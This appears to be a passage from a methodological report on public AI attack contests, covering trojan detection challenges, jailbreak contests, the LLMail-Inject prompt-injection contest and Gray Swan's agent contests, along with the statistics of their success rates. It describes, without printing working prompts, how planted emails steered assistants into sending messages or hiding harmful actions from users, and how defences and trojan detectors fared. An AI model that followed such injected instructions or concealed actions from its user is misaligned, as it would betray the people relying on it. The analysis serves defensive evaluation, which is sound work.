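| Final | 4 | Oxford Flowers, Oxford Pets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | One scored submission |

The organisers trained all the hidden classifiers from scratch, so that nobody could find them online, and ran the programs without internet access. Three of the four sets in the final used new images. The fourth combined the images from one public set with the network design from the other, so the organisers could compare each program's scores on fairly familiar and unfamiliar material. Jiang and colleagues give no scores for any stage, so their account does not show whether the programs that led in development also did well in the final.

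The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 let some entrants create the hidden material for others. In its main round, teams had to identify which image classifiers contained trojans. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them with trojans, and split them equally between training, validation and test. According to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge*, teams could submit five times a day on the validation networks but only five times in total on the test networks.

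In a separate track, entrants built trojans that existing detectors would miss. The organisers then used the runner-up's method to train 1,000 new networks for a final round, half of them with trojans. The detection teams had three days and five submissions to tell the trojaned networks from the clean ones. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a detector rates a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50.

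| Detector | Main test | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Exness, a competing team | 99.98 | 99.7 |
| Neural Cleanse, an older method | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| MNTD, an older method | 63.4 | 49.8 |
| ABS, an older method | 62.9 | 49.0 |

Exness is the only team in the published top three of both rounds, and its score barely fell. The three older methods lost 13 to 14 points each, and two of them did no better than guessing in the final. Without these older methods for comparison, the near-perfect scores in the final might only have shown that the new trojans were easy to find. But the networks also changed between rounds. The main round used networks trained on four image collections, while the final used only networks that classify handwritten digits. The older methods may have lost points because of that change, and Exness might have done worse on evasive trojans in other kinds of network.

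Using a competitor's trojans also reduced, but did not remove, a problem with the European Space Agency's trojan hunt, where the winner could rely on the organisers' taste in triggers. Here the organisers still chose the two general types of trigger. Two teams scored 100 in the final, so it was too easy and did not separate the best detectors.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Teams received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the remaining triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the organisers changed the models between phases. In the development models, teams could easily find other texts that produced the outputs more reliably than the planted triggers did. The organisers tried to correct this in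 the test models, but succeeded only slightly.

Half of a team's score measured whether its triggers worked, and most teams came close to 100% on this. The other half, recall, measured how closely their triggers resembled the planted ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The best recall was about 0.16, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17. Maloyan and colleagues give no recall for the development phase, so we can't calculate whether it dropped in the test phase. A drop would mean little anyway, because the best teams did no better than random sentences. Their methods may have been poor, or the planted triggers may have been impossible to find with the information provided.

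Late-revealed models also stop being new once teams start working on them. During the test phase of the 2023 contest, one team discovered and used a property of the models that made its search much faster. However, the organisers limited what teams could learn from each other's results. After the contest closed, Mazeika (2023) told entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the test leaderboards would appear at a workshop about a month later.

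The European Space Agency's trojan hunt used an ordinary hidden split of its 45 models. Kotowski and colleagues spread triggers affecting one, two or three data channels evenly between the public and private parts. They publish team scores only for the private part, so readers cannot calculate any team's drop from public to private. They also list the smallest error any submission achieved on each trigger, as a share of the trigger's range. These errors average 1.1% for the 15 public triggers and 1.6% for the 30 private ones, but they vary so much between triggers that chance could easily produce this difference.

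### Hidden models and hidden requests

Two attack contests give a better idea of how much results change when the test material changes. AI Singapore and the CyberSG R&D Programme Office ran the Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs from July to September 2024. In its first part, teams wrote one prompt for each of 50 known harmful requests, and each prompt had to work unchanged on three models. Two were the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the organisers did not disclose the third.

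Jia, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1*, explain that the public leaderboard covered only the two named models. The private leaderboard combined all three success rates $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ in a harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_1}+\frac{1}{r_2}+\frac{1}{r_3}}$$

The harmonic mean rewards attacks that work everywhere. For success rates of 80%, 20% and 50%, it is only 36%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%.

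The top ten teams succeeded on 76% of requests with Llama 2, 86% with Vicuna and 82% with the undisclosed model, so on average their attacks worked about as well on a model the teams had never seen. The 82% is somewhat inflated because success on the hidden model helped decide which teams were in the top ten. The team in sixth place on the public leaderboard is missing from the private top ten. If the same entry counted on both leaderboards and the team dropped out only because of its results on the hidden model, at most 27 of its 50 prompts worked on that model.

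In the second part, the organisers hid the requests too. The ten finalists submitted programs that generated attacks, and the organisers ran the programs on 35 hidden requests against Llama 2 and two undisclosed models. The table shows success rates for the final entries of the five best teams.

| Team | Llama 2, known requests | Llama 2, unseen requests | Hidden model 1, unseen requests | Hidden model 2, unseen requests |
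|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAttack | 96% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| ModelCrackers | 94% | 74% | 80% | 74% |
| Safety_LLM_Astar | 84% | 71% | 80% | 71% |
| ARedTeam | 88% | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| suibianwanwan | 82% | 71% | 63% | 69% |
| Average | 89% | 75% | 76% | 78% |

Llama 2 was a target in both parts, so a change of model can't explain the 14-point fall in the second and third columns. The hidden models were slightly easier to break than Llama 2 on the unseen requests. New requests therefore seem to have lowered these teams' success rates more than new models did. Some lower-ranked teams did far worse. One succeeded on 62% of the known requests with Llama 2 but only 6% of the unseen ones.

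Some of the fall may come from the change in what teams submitted. They could check and improve every prompt by hand in the first part, but had to rely on a program in the second. The new requests may also have been harder, which would have lowered every team's score. Organisers then rechecked the five best entries by hand, which swapped second and third place.

ATLAS 2025, a contest on models that read both images and text, also changed the requests and added a model for its second phase. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Pushing the Limits of Safety* that 86 teams entered the first phase, where they used 180 known harmful requests to attack two open models whose internal workings they could study. The top 20 teams then had three weeks to attack the same two models and a third whose internals they could not see, using new requests from more challenging categories.

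Each team's score was its average success rate across the models. Among the 18 teams on both leaderboards, the mean score fell from 78% in the first phase to 62% in the second. Thirteen teams did worse and five did better. The top four teams from the first phase came ninth, sixth, eighth and eleventh in the second, and the second-phase winner had come fifteenth in the first. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

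The closed model alone cannot explain the fall. If a team with a first-phase score of $m$ had done equally well on the open models and failed every time on the closed model, its second score would have been $\frac{2}{3}m$. Five of the 18 teams scored lower than that, so they must have done worse on the open models too. The new requests are the most likely reason, though a team could also have replaced a good method with a bad one. The leaderboards give one score per team rather than one per model, so they don't show how much of the remaining drop came from the closed model.

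Teams also changed their methods between phases. The eventual winner decided its first approach was poor and reworked its attacks before the second phase. Its rise from 67% to 94% is therefore weak evidence of how well its original attacks would have worked on the new material. To measure that, the organisers would have had to collect each team's finished program at the end of the first phase and run it on the new material, as the Singapore contest did for its unseen requests.

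### LLMail-Inject's second phase

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect prompt injection contest with 839 participants. Between phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and stopped attackers from reusing what had worked before. A simulated assistant summarised its user's emails or answered questions about them. The attacker could put one email into the inbox and tried to make the assistant send a message that the user had not asked for.

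An attack had to pass several stages. The assistant's search had to retrieve the attacker's email, the defences had to let it through, and the assistant had to use its email tool with the right recipient and content. In the hardest setting, the assistant's message also had to contain a figure from another email. After each attempt, the attackers learned which stages they had passed, but they never saw the assistant's reply. They knew which defence they faced, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

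The first phase ran from 9 December 2024 to 3 February 2025. It had 40 sub-levels, one for each combination of four inbox settings, five defences and two models, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3. The defences were:

- Spotlighting, which marks the text of emails so that the model can tell it apart from instructions.
- A text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products.
- TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal activity that an email has distracted it from its task.
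- A second language model that screens the emails.
- All of these together.

In this phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, and about 3,000 (0.8%) passed every stage. Attackers had to balance the strength of an attack against the need to avoid detection. Of the roughly 183,000 emails that a defence flagged, 12% would otherwise have succeeded, compared with fewer than 2% of the 180,000 that reached the assistant without being flagged.

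For the second phase, from 13 March to 17 April 2025, the organisers updated the classifier and TaskTracker. They rewrote the screening model's instructions using the attacks that had fooled it, gave the assistant extra warnings, and removed certain control markers from emails. They also added a blocklist to stop attackers from resubmitting successful attacks from the first phase, including reworded versions.

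An exact-match list would miss an attack if someone changed one word, so the blocklist works by similarity. For each sentence $s$ from a successful attack, a language model writes $k$ paraphrases $s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(k)}$. Another model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that the program can calculate a distance $d$ between two meanings. The blocked sentence then gets its own threshold, the distance to its most remote paraphrase:

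$$\theta_s=\max_{1\le i\le k} d\bigl(s,s^{(i)}\bigr)$$

The blocklist rejects a new sentence if it lies within this distance of $s$. Separate thresholds work better than a single one because some sentences have many natural rewordings and others have few. If the same language model writes one more paraphrase, the chance that it lies further from $s$ than all $k$ earlier ones is at most $1/(k+1)$, or 5% with 19 paraphrases. As Abdelnabi and colleagues point out, this bound does not apply to people who reword attacks in other ways, and contestants had good reason to do so.

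The second phase had 24 sub-levels and 90,916 submissions, and 110 new teams joined. Attackers did worse than in the first phase. Nobody got past the full set of defences when it protected GPT-4o mini, whereas 17% of the teams that attempted this combination in the hardest inbox setting of the first phase had solved it. The share of distinct emails that got an assistant to use its email tool, whether or not a defence flagged them, fell from 15% (25,323 of 169,598) to 10% (3,688 of 38,497).

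Better defences are only one possible reason. The organisers dropped two of the four inbox settings, including the hardest, so the sub-levels do not match those in the first phase. Each sub-level also received about 3,800 submissions on average, compared with 9,300 in the first phase. This matters because teams often needed many attempts to succeed. In the first phase, teams that eventually beat the screening model made an average of 506 submissions before they did so. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each change contributed, and that they meant the second phase to expose stronger defences to new attacks, not to serve as a controlled experiment.

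The defences also raised false alarms on real workplace emails. In a sample of 1,000, individual detectors flagged up to about 6%, and the full set flagged 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider this rate too high for ordinary use. A company that loosened the defences to let more genuine emails through might also let in some of the attacks that failed in the contest.

### Swapping attacks and defences between phases

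After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on the attacks from both phases. They counted only emails that had led an assistant to use its email tool. The table shows what share of these emails each detector caught.

| Detector | Phase 1 attacks | Phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
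| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Screening model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The newer classifier's detection rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher than the older one's on both sets of attacks, and both versions' rates were 18 to 19 points lower on the second set than on the first. Testing both versions on both sets separates the improvement in the defence from the change in the attacks, which the contest itself could not do. Testing only the older version on the first set and the newer one on the second would show the detection rate falling from 60.4% to 48.7%, which could wrongly suggest that the update had made the classifier worse.

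All versions of TaskTracker, which looks inside the model, caught more of the second set of attacks than of the first. The second phase's attacks were therefore easier for this kind of detector, even though they were harder for one that looks only at the text.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried the contest's attacks on models that had not taken part. One was Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against it on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of the contest's attacks got it to use the email tool without permission. The rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for GPT-5, although at most 0.2% of attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 on earlier benchmarks for agents.

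Many of those benchmarks combine a few attack templates with many situations, so a model can score well by resisting a few kinds of wording. The contest's emails came from hundreds of people, and many of them read like ordinary work messages. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the replay counted any unauthorised use of the tool and did not require the attack to evade a separate defence. The replay is also a static test, so the 32% greatly understates how often a determined attacker could succeed against Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues broke it 96% of the time with adaptive attacks.

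Changing the task made the attacks less effective but did not stop them. When the researchers moved the same emails from the email assistant to an agent that analysed data, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 58% to 37%. They also had a language model rewrite successful attacks for other purposes, and these got GPT-4o to delete calendar entries 45% of the time and upload files to an outside server 28% of the time. A defence that blocks only the original emails would thus leave much of the danger.

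In a further test, GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks based on a summary of the techniques in the second phase. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so the figures show that some of the techniques still work but don't measure how vulnerable these models are.

### How different should the late material be?

If the final closely resembles practice, attackers can pass it by repeating what they remember. If everything in it is new, they may fail for so many reasons that the organiser learns little from it. Suppose attackers have practised on an agent that books travel behind one particular filter. The organiser could make the final different to several degrees:

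| Material in the final | What success shows | What failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The same task with new names and dates | The attacks survive small changes | The attacks depended on exact details |
| A new harmful goal for the same agent | The attackers can steer the agent in more than one way | The attacks suited only one goal, or the new goal is harder |
| The same task on another company's model | The attacks do not depend on one model | The attacks suited only one model, or the new model is more robust |
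| An agent that pays invoices, on another model behind another filter | The attackers' skill is general | Any of these things |

The organiser should decide what to hide based on how the result will be used. A company that plans to replace the model behind its travel agent needs to know whether attacks on one model also work on another, so the organiser should hide a model and keep the task. A company that wants the same agent to start paying invoices needs hidden scenarios. The organiser learns most by changing one thing and keeping the rest. If two things must change, some of the old material should stay in the final, as Llama 2 did in Singapore, so that at least one comparison differs in only one respect.

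Even then, a fall in the success rate may mean only that the new material is harder. A second group of attackers who have not practised can help to show this. Let $P$ be the success rate of the practised group and $F$ that of the fresh group, each measured on the old and the new scenarios:

$$\text{gain from practice that did not carry over}=(P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}})-(F_{\text{old}}-F_{\text{new}})$$

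Suppose the practised group falls from 60% on the old scenarios to 35% on the new ones, while the fresh group scores 40% on the old and 30% on the new. The new scenarios are then about 10 points harder, and the practised group lost the other 15 points because some of its skills worked only on the old ones. Practice added 20 points on the old scenarios and 5 on the new ones. This assumes that the new scenarios are equally harder for both groups, which fails when either group already scores close to 0% or 100%.

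The fresh group should consist of people with similar skills, assigned at random. An automated attacker with a fixed budget is a cheaper substitute and serves the same purpose as the older detectors in the 2022 trojan contest. LLMail-Inject had new and returning participants in its second phase, but they had chosen when to join, so a difference between them might reflect skill as much as practice. One of the successful second-phase teams had missed the first phase and worked for only six days, which suggests that long practice was not essential.

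An organiser can try out the final beforehand on a few people who will not compete. If they all succeed or all fail, the final will not separate the entrants. The trial should also confirm that the task is possible, which remained in doubt in the 2023 trojan contest. Someone who knows where the weakness is can check this by attempting the task.

A small supply of scenarios limits how many changes an organiser can study. With 40 independent scenarios, an organiser could use ten for each of the four combinations of old or new task and old or new model. If a team's true success rate were 50% throughout, the difference between its scores in any two combinations would have a standard deviation of 22 points. Comparing only two conditions, with 20 scenarios each, would reduce that to 16 points, which is still too much noise to judge one team.

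## What an attack success rate from a public contest measures

A single team's score on only about 40 scenarios is too noisy to be very informative, so organisers of attack contests also pool everyone's attempts and publish a success rate for each model. Gray Swan's two large contests on AI agents together collected about two million attempts. The precision of their rates depends on what counts as an attempt and how many attempts were separate tests of the model, so the rates may be less exact than the fraction of a percentage point they appear to be accurate to.

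### Two contests with AI agents as targets

In the first contest, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* sorts the contest's 44 scenarios into four groups: leaking private information, adopting goals that override safety rules, producing forbidden content and taking forbidden actions. Participants used direct chat and indirect prompt injection, and they successfully attacked every model in every scenario.

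Gray Swan (2025) published the number of breaks and chats for each model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on had the lowest rate, 1.47% (1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats), and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, 6.49% (4,951 in 76,228). The top five competitors tied on 924 unique breaks each, so the organisers ranked them by speed. If a unique break means a pairing of a model with a scenario, each of the five had broken 95% of the 968 possible pairings.

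The organisers then built a test from the successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter judge, kept up to five for each model-scenario pair, and ran the resulting 4,700 on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one query per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the share was close to 100% for most models, and with 100 queries, nearly every model failed in nearly every scenario. These figures apply to an attacker who already has working attacks, and a contestant starting from nothing would need many more tries.

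The second contest used only indirect prompt injection and set a harder goal. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent that was checking for urgent emails mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 18 scenarios involved agents with specialised tools, 15 coding agents and eight agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard.

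| | First contest | Second contest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks, with results published in March 2026 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 counted |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Chats | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

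### How the organisers protected the figures

Both contests hid the models' names so that participants could not pick a target by its reputation. The second also gave each participant a different set of false names, listed them alphabetically, and preselected the first model on the list. This made the preselected model effectively random and made it hard for participants to tell each other which model was weakest.

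The organisers released new scenarios in waves, with four waves in the first contest and two in the second, which limited how long anyone could tune an attack to one scenario. The second contest also had a pilot wave of four scenarios, which the organisers left out of the published rates. GPT-5.1 joined the second contest at the start of the last wave, so its rate covers a different set of scenarios from the other models' rates.

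The organisers of the second contest removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts, which match only if the texts are identical. An attacker who changed one word could therefore have the same idea counted again.

In the second contest, 32 of the 41 scenarios used two judges, a program and a language model. Seven used only the program and two used only the language model. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the target call. The language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. Its input excluded the attacker's text, which made it harder for attackers to manipulate. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues chose the pass mark from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

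In the first contest, scenarios that needed a language model as judge used three and took the majority verdict. Participants could appeal a limited number of rejections a day to a stronger model, and then to people at the UK AI Security Institute. Appeals could correct wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, because participants don't appeal their own successes. When the organisers read a sample of accepted attacks, they found several that followed the wording of the rules but not their purpose. One scenario required the agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but a participant got credit even though the agent had been misled into thinking the price was legal.

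Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how such errors distort a rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is then

$$t\,\alpha+u\,(1-\alpha)$$

If the true attack success rate is 0.5% and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 0.5% of failures, the measured rate will be about 0.95%, and more than half of the recorded successes will be false. The share of false successes is highest for robust models because they have few real ones.

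A judge's errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But it misses more failures than it falsely reports for one model and does the reverse for the other, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. They recommend checking and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for every model.

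### The choice of denominator

The second contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of its chats but 12.8% of its submissions. In each chat, a participant tried an attack and saw the agent's response, then could submit the attack for judging. Participants made about four chats for every submission and presumably submitted the ones that looked successful, so the 12.8% partly measures how well people recognise a success. The 3.2% may be slightly too low because it counts unsubmitted successes as failures.

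Something similar may explain why the published success rates for the first contest differ. Gray Swan's table works out to 3.5% of chats, and Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives one violation every 25 chats, or 4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports 12.7% overall, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. It defines the rate as successes divided by user sessions, but 12.7% is so close to the second contest's 12.8% that the denominator may include only judged submissions.

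An attack success rate also depends on how the contest defines success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of chats and met the other criteria for a successful attack in about 53% of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in 23.7% of the chats where it took the harmful action. Its published rate of 0.5% therefore implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of chats and usually gave the user some sign of it.

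| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with a harmful action that met all criteria | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| Chats with a harmful action, hidden or not | About 2% | About 16% | 8 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35% | 100% | 3 |

Claude is the more robust model on every measure, but a company could cite the same contest to describe it as either three times or 17 times as robust. A company whose staff read every reply might find the first row sufficient. If the agent can send money, the second row is more relevant, because staff who notice a transfer afterwards may not be able to recover the money.

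The way a contest awards points also affects the success rate per chat. Suppose a model fails half the time in one scenario and 1% of the time in another. If attackers try both equally often, the rate is 25.5%. If each attacker instead stops after one success in each scenario, the easy one takes two chats on average and the hard one takes 100, so the rate is two successes in 102 chats, or about 2%. The first contest ranked people by unique breaks, so they had a reason to move on after succeeding. Its data fit this pattern. The four models with the lowest rates received 98,000 to 119,000 chats each, while the three with the highest received 57,000 to 76,000.

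Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. They examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 replies per request and the older one had only one.

The overall rates of 3.5% and 3.2% in Gray Swan's two contests do not show whether models became more resistant to attack, because the models, scenarios and attackers all changed, and only the second contest required concealment. Overall rates are hard to compare even within the second contest, because three models could not process images and were not tested on the eight screen-based scenarios. Leaving out those scenarios can affect a model's overall rate. For example, Gemini's rate was 16.2% on them and 8.9% on the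 scenarios with specialised tools.

### Twelve thousand attempts and 37 scenarios

Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5% comes from about 12,000 chats. If these were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.13 percentage points. But the attackers broke the model in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample of the tasks an agent might face, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 22% to 51%. Even this interval somewhat overstates the precision, because the organisers wrote the scenarios by hand rather than sampling them at random.

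The attempts are not independent either, since the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of all activity. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If person $i$ makes $m_i$ attempts and any two attempts by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the design effect is

$$1+(\tilde m-1)\rho,\qquad \tilde m=\frac{\sum_i m_i^2}{\sum_i m_i}$$

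Suppose 50 people made 88% of the 12,000 attempts on one model and 90 others made the rest, with equal shares within each group. Then $\tilde m$ is about 188. With a correlation of only 0.05, the variance is about ten times as large, and the margin grows from 0.13 to 0.4 percentage points. A published rate of 0.5% could then reflect a true rate between 0.1% and 0.9% for attackers of this kind.

A single participant can change the results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues found one attack template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. One participant had contributed all 63 versions in their sample. The success counts for two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply when participants found templates that worked widely. These models would probably have looked safer if a few people had not taken part during those two weeks.

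*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that attackers kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of a plateau. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, though, because a reworded copy of an earlier attack also counts as a success. A plot of newly broken scenarios, or of distinct attack ideas, would better show whether they did.

Uneven effort seems a smaller problem in the second contest. Most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers, and models with more attackers did not have noticeably higher rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues conclude that the differences between models reflect the models themselves. This is plausible for large gaps, such as 0.5% against 8.5%. The evidence is weaker for the order of Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, at 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%, because the attackers on each model may have differed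 in skill or time spent.

A sample of 13 models is small for drawing conclusions about models in general. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate, and rightly call it statistically insignificant. The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with both no relationship and a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be more robust.

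### Conditions that differ from real use

The organisers switched off reasoning for ten of the 13 models, to make the comparison fair to models that cannot reason before they answer. The exceptions were Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the organisers later reran a set of successful attacks on Kimi K2, the attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. In the first contest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly lower attack success rate with reasoning than without it (1.47% against 1.61%), but o3-mini had a higher rate when set to reason for longer (4.75% against 4.23%). Readers therefore cannot infer from these contests how the ten models would have done with reasoning on.

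The organisers also asked developers to turn off any separate filters that normally screen a model's input and output. This works for comparing models, but a customer who buys a model with such a filter gets a different system from the one in the contest.

Each published success rests on a single run, and many attacks did not work again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the rerun attacks succeeded a second time. Some attacks will inevitably fail when rerun, because a model's replies vary and people submit the try that worked. An attack that succeeds one time in five looks perfectly reliable if the attacker submits only the successful reply. That unreliability hardly matters to a criminal who can try again, but a developer who wants to know whether a fix works should run each attack many times before and after the fix.

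Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the rates average over beginners and experts, and over first drafts and finished attacks, so a skilled person with the same information could achieve a success rate well above 0.5%. They also warn, more soundly, that because effort was uneven, absolute rates "should not be interpreted as measures of model security" in real use.

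In the article on Gray Swan's website, Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is serious, since a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack. If an agent reads 10,000 emails a day and two of them carry attacks as good as the average contest entry, it will fail about once every 100 days, not 50 times a day. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often people attack, which no contest can measure.

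### When nobody breaks a model

A contest may also end with no successes against some model. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with this at 95% confidence is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 attempts all fail, as in FAR.AI's random search, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. This limit rises quickly if the attempts are copies of one another. In the extreme case, every copy of an idea fails whenever the first one does, so the limit depends only on the number of distinct ideas.

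| Distinct ideas among 1,000 failed attempts | Upper limit on the success rate of a new idea |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 5 | 45% |

Most contests fall between these extremes, because repeating an attack on a model whose replies vary provides some information. An organiser who reports zero breaks should therefore also report how many people tried and how many different approaches they used.

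The same caution applies to the 24 scenarios in which nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5. If attackers spread their 12,000 chats evenly, each scenario received about 324. Even if all those attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.9% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. If nobody had broken the model in any of the 37 scenarios, such a crowd might still be able to break it in up to 8% of similar scenarios.

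### Attacks moved to other models

The organisers of both contests reran attacks on models other than their original targets to learn whether each attack exploited one model's quirks or a weakness that many models share. In the first contest, according to Zou, between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, and attacks that had succeeded against robust models worked on more models than other attacks did.

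Dziemian, Lin and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks from each pairing of a model with a scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the 13 contest models and two models that were not in the contest, leaving out the screen-based scenarios for models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2.5% of runs and Qwen3 VL in 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the contest, failed in 45%, less often than Qwen3 VL or Nova 1 Premier (51%). Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed in 16%.

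The results by source were lopsided:

| Attacks that had succeeded on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% across all models |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

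CAISI also highlights that attacks on robust models often carried over to weaker ones, but seldom the reverse. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

The table also fits a simpler explanation, in which each attack has a certain strength, each model has a certain resistance, and an attack works whenever its strength is greater. Any attack that beats the most resistant model would then beat the others too, even if all attacks exploit the same kind of weakness. The choice of scenarios probably adds to the effect. The Claude Opus attacks came only from scenarios in which that model failed, which are likely to be easier than average for attackers, while the attacks on weak models came from nearly all scenarios. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would separate the effect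 of scenario choice from that of attack strength. Participants also adapted attacks from one model to another during the contest, which may have made transfer look more common.

The evidence about the strongest model is also limited. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, so their 44% transfer rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even if the attacks were independent. Those 44 also affect the model's own score, because the rerun included each model's original attacks. If half of them worked again, they caused about 22 of its roughly 67 failures, and its failure rate on attacks made for other models was about 1.7%, compared with 2.5% overall.

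Rerunning old attacks takes little effort and gives early warning to a company that is about to change models. If the attacks still work, the new model is unsafe against people who know them. A low success rate is less informative because most of the old attacks were on weak models, including 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. An organiser could give each source model equal weight, or publish the results by source model, so that many easy attacks don't hide a few that work on almost every model.

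### Contests that pay for documented flaws

Some contests ask participants to document how a model fails in general, instead of counting individual failures. The 2023 event at DEF CON invited attendees to find individual failures in several companies' models. Its successor in August 2024, Generative Red Team 2, used only the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the second event as less flashy and more procedural (CSET 2024). Participants had to show that OLMo departed from its model card, a document that sets out what a model should and should not do, and that it was statistically likely to do so.

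*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. At first, the judges sent most reports back, usually because they showed one example of a known type of failure. On the first day, the organisers introduced two rewards, $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. This kept people motivated, but jailbreaks were so easy to mass-produce that the organisers stopped paying $50 for them by the evening. One security engineer who had relied on single jailbreaks then learned to document general failures and earned $2,350 in total.

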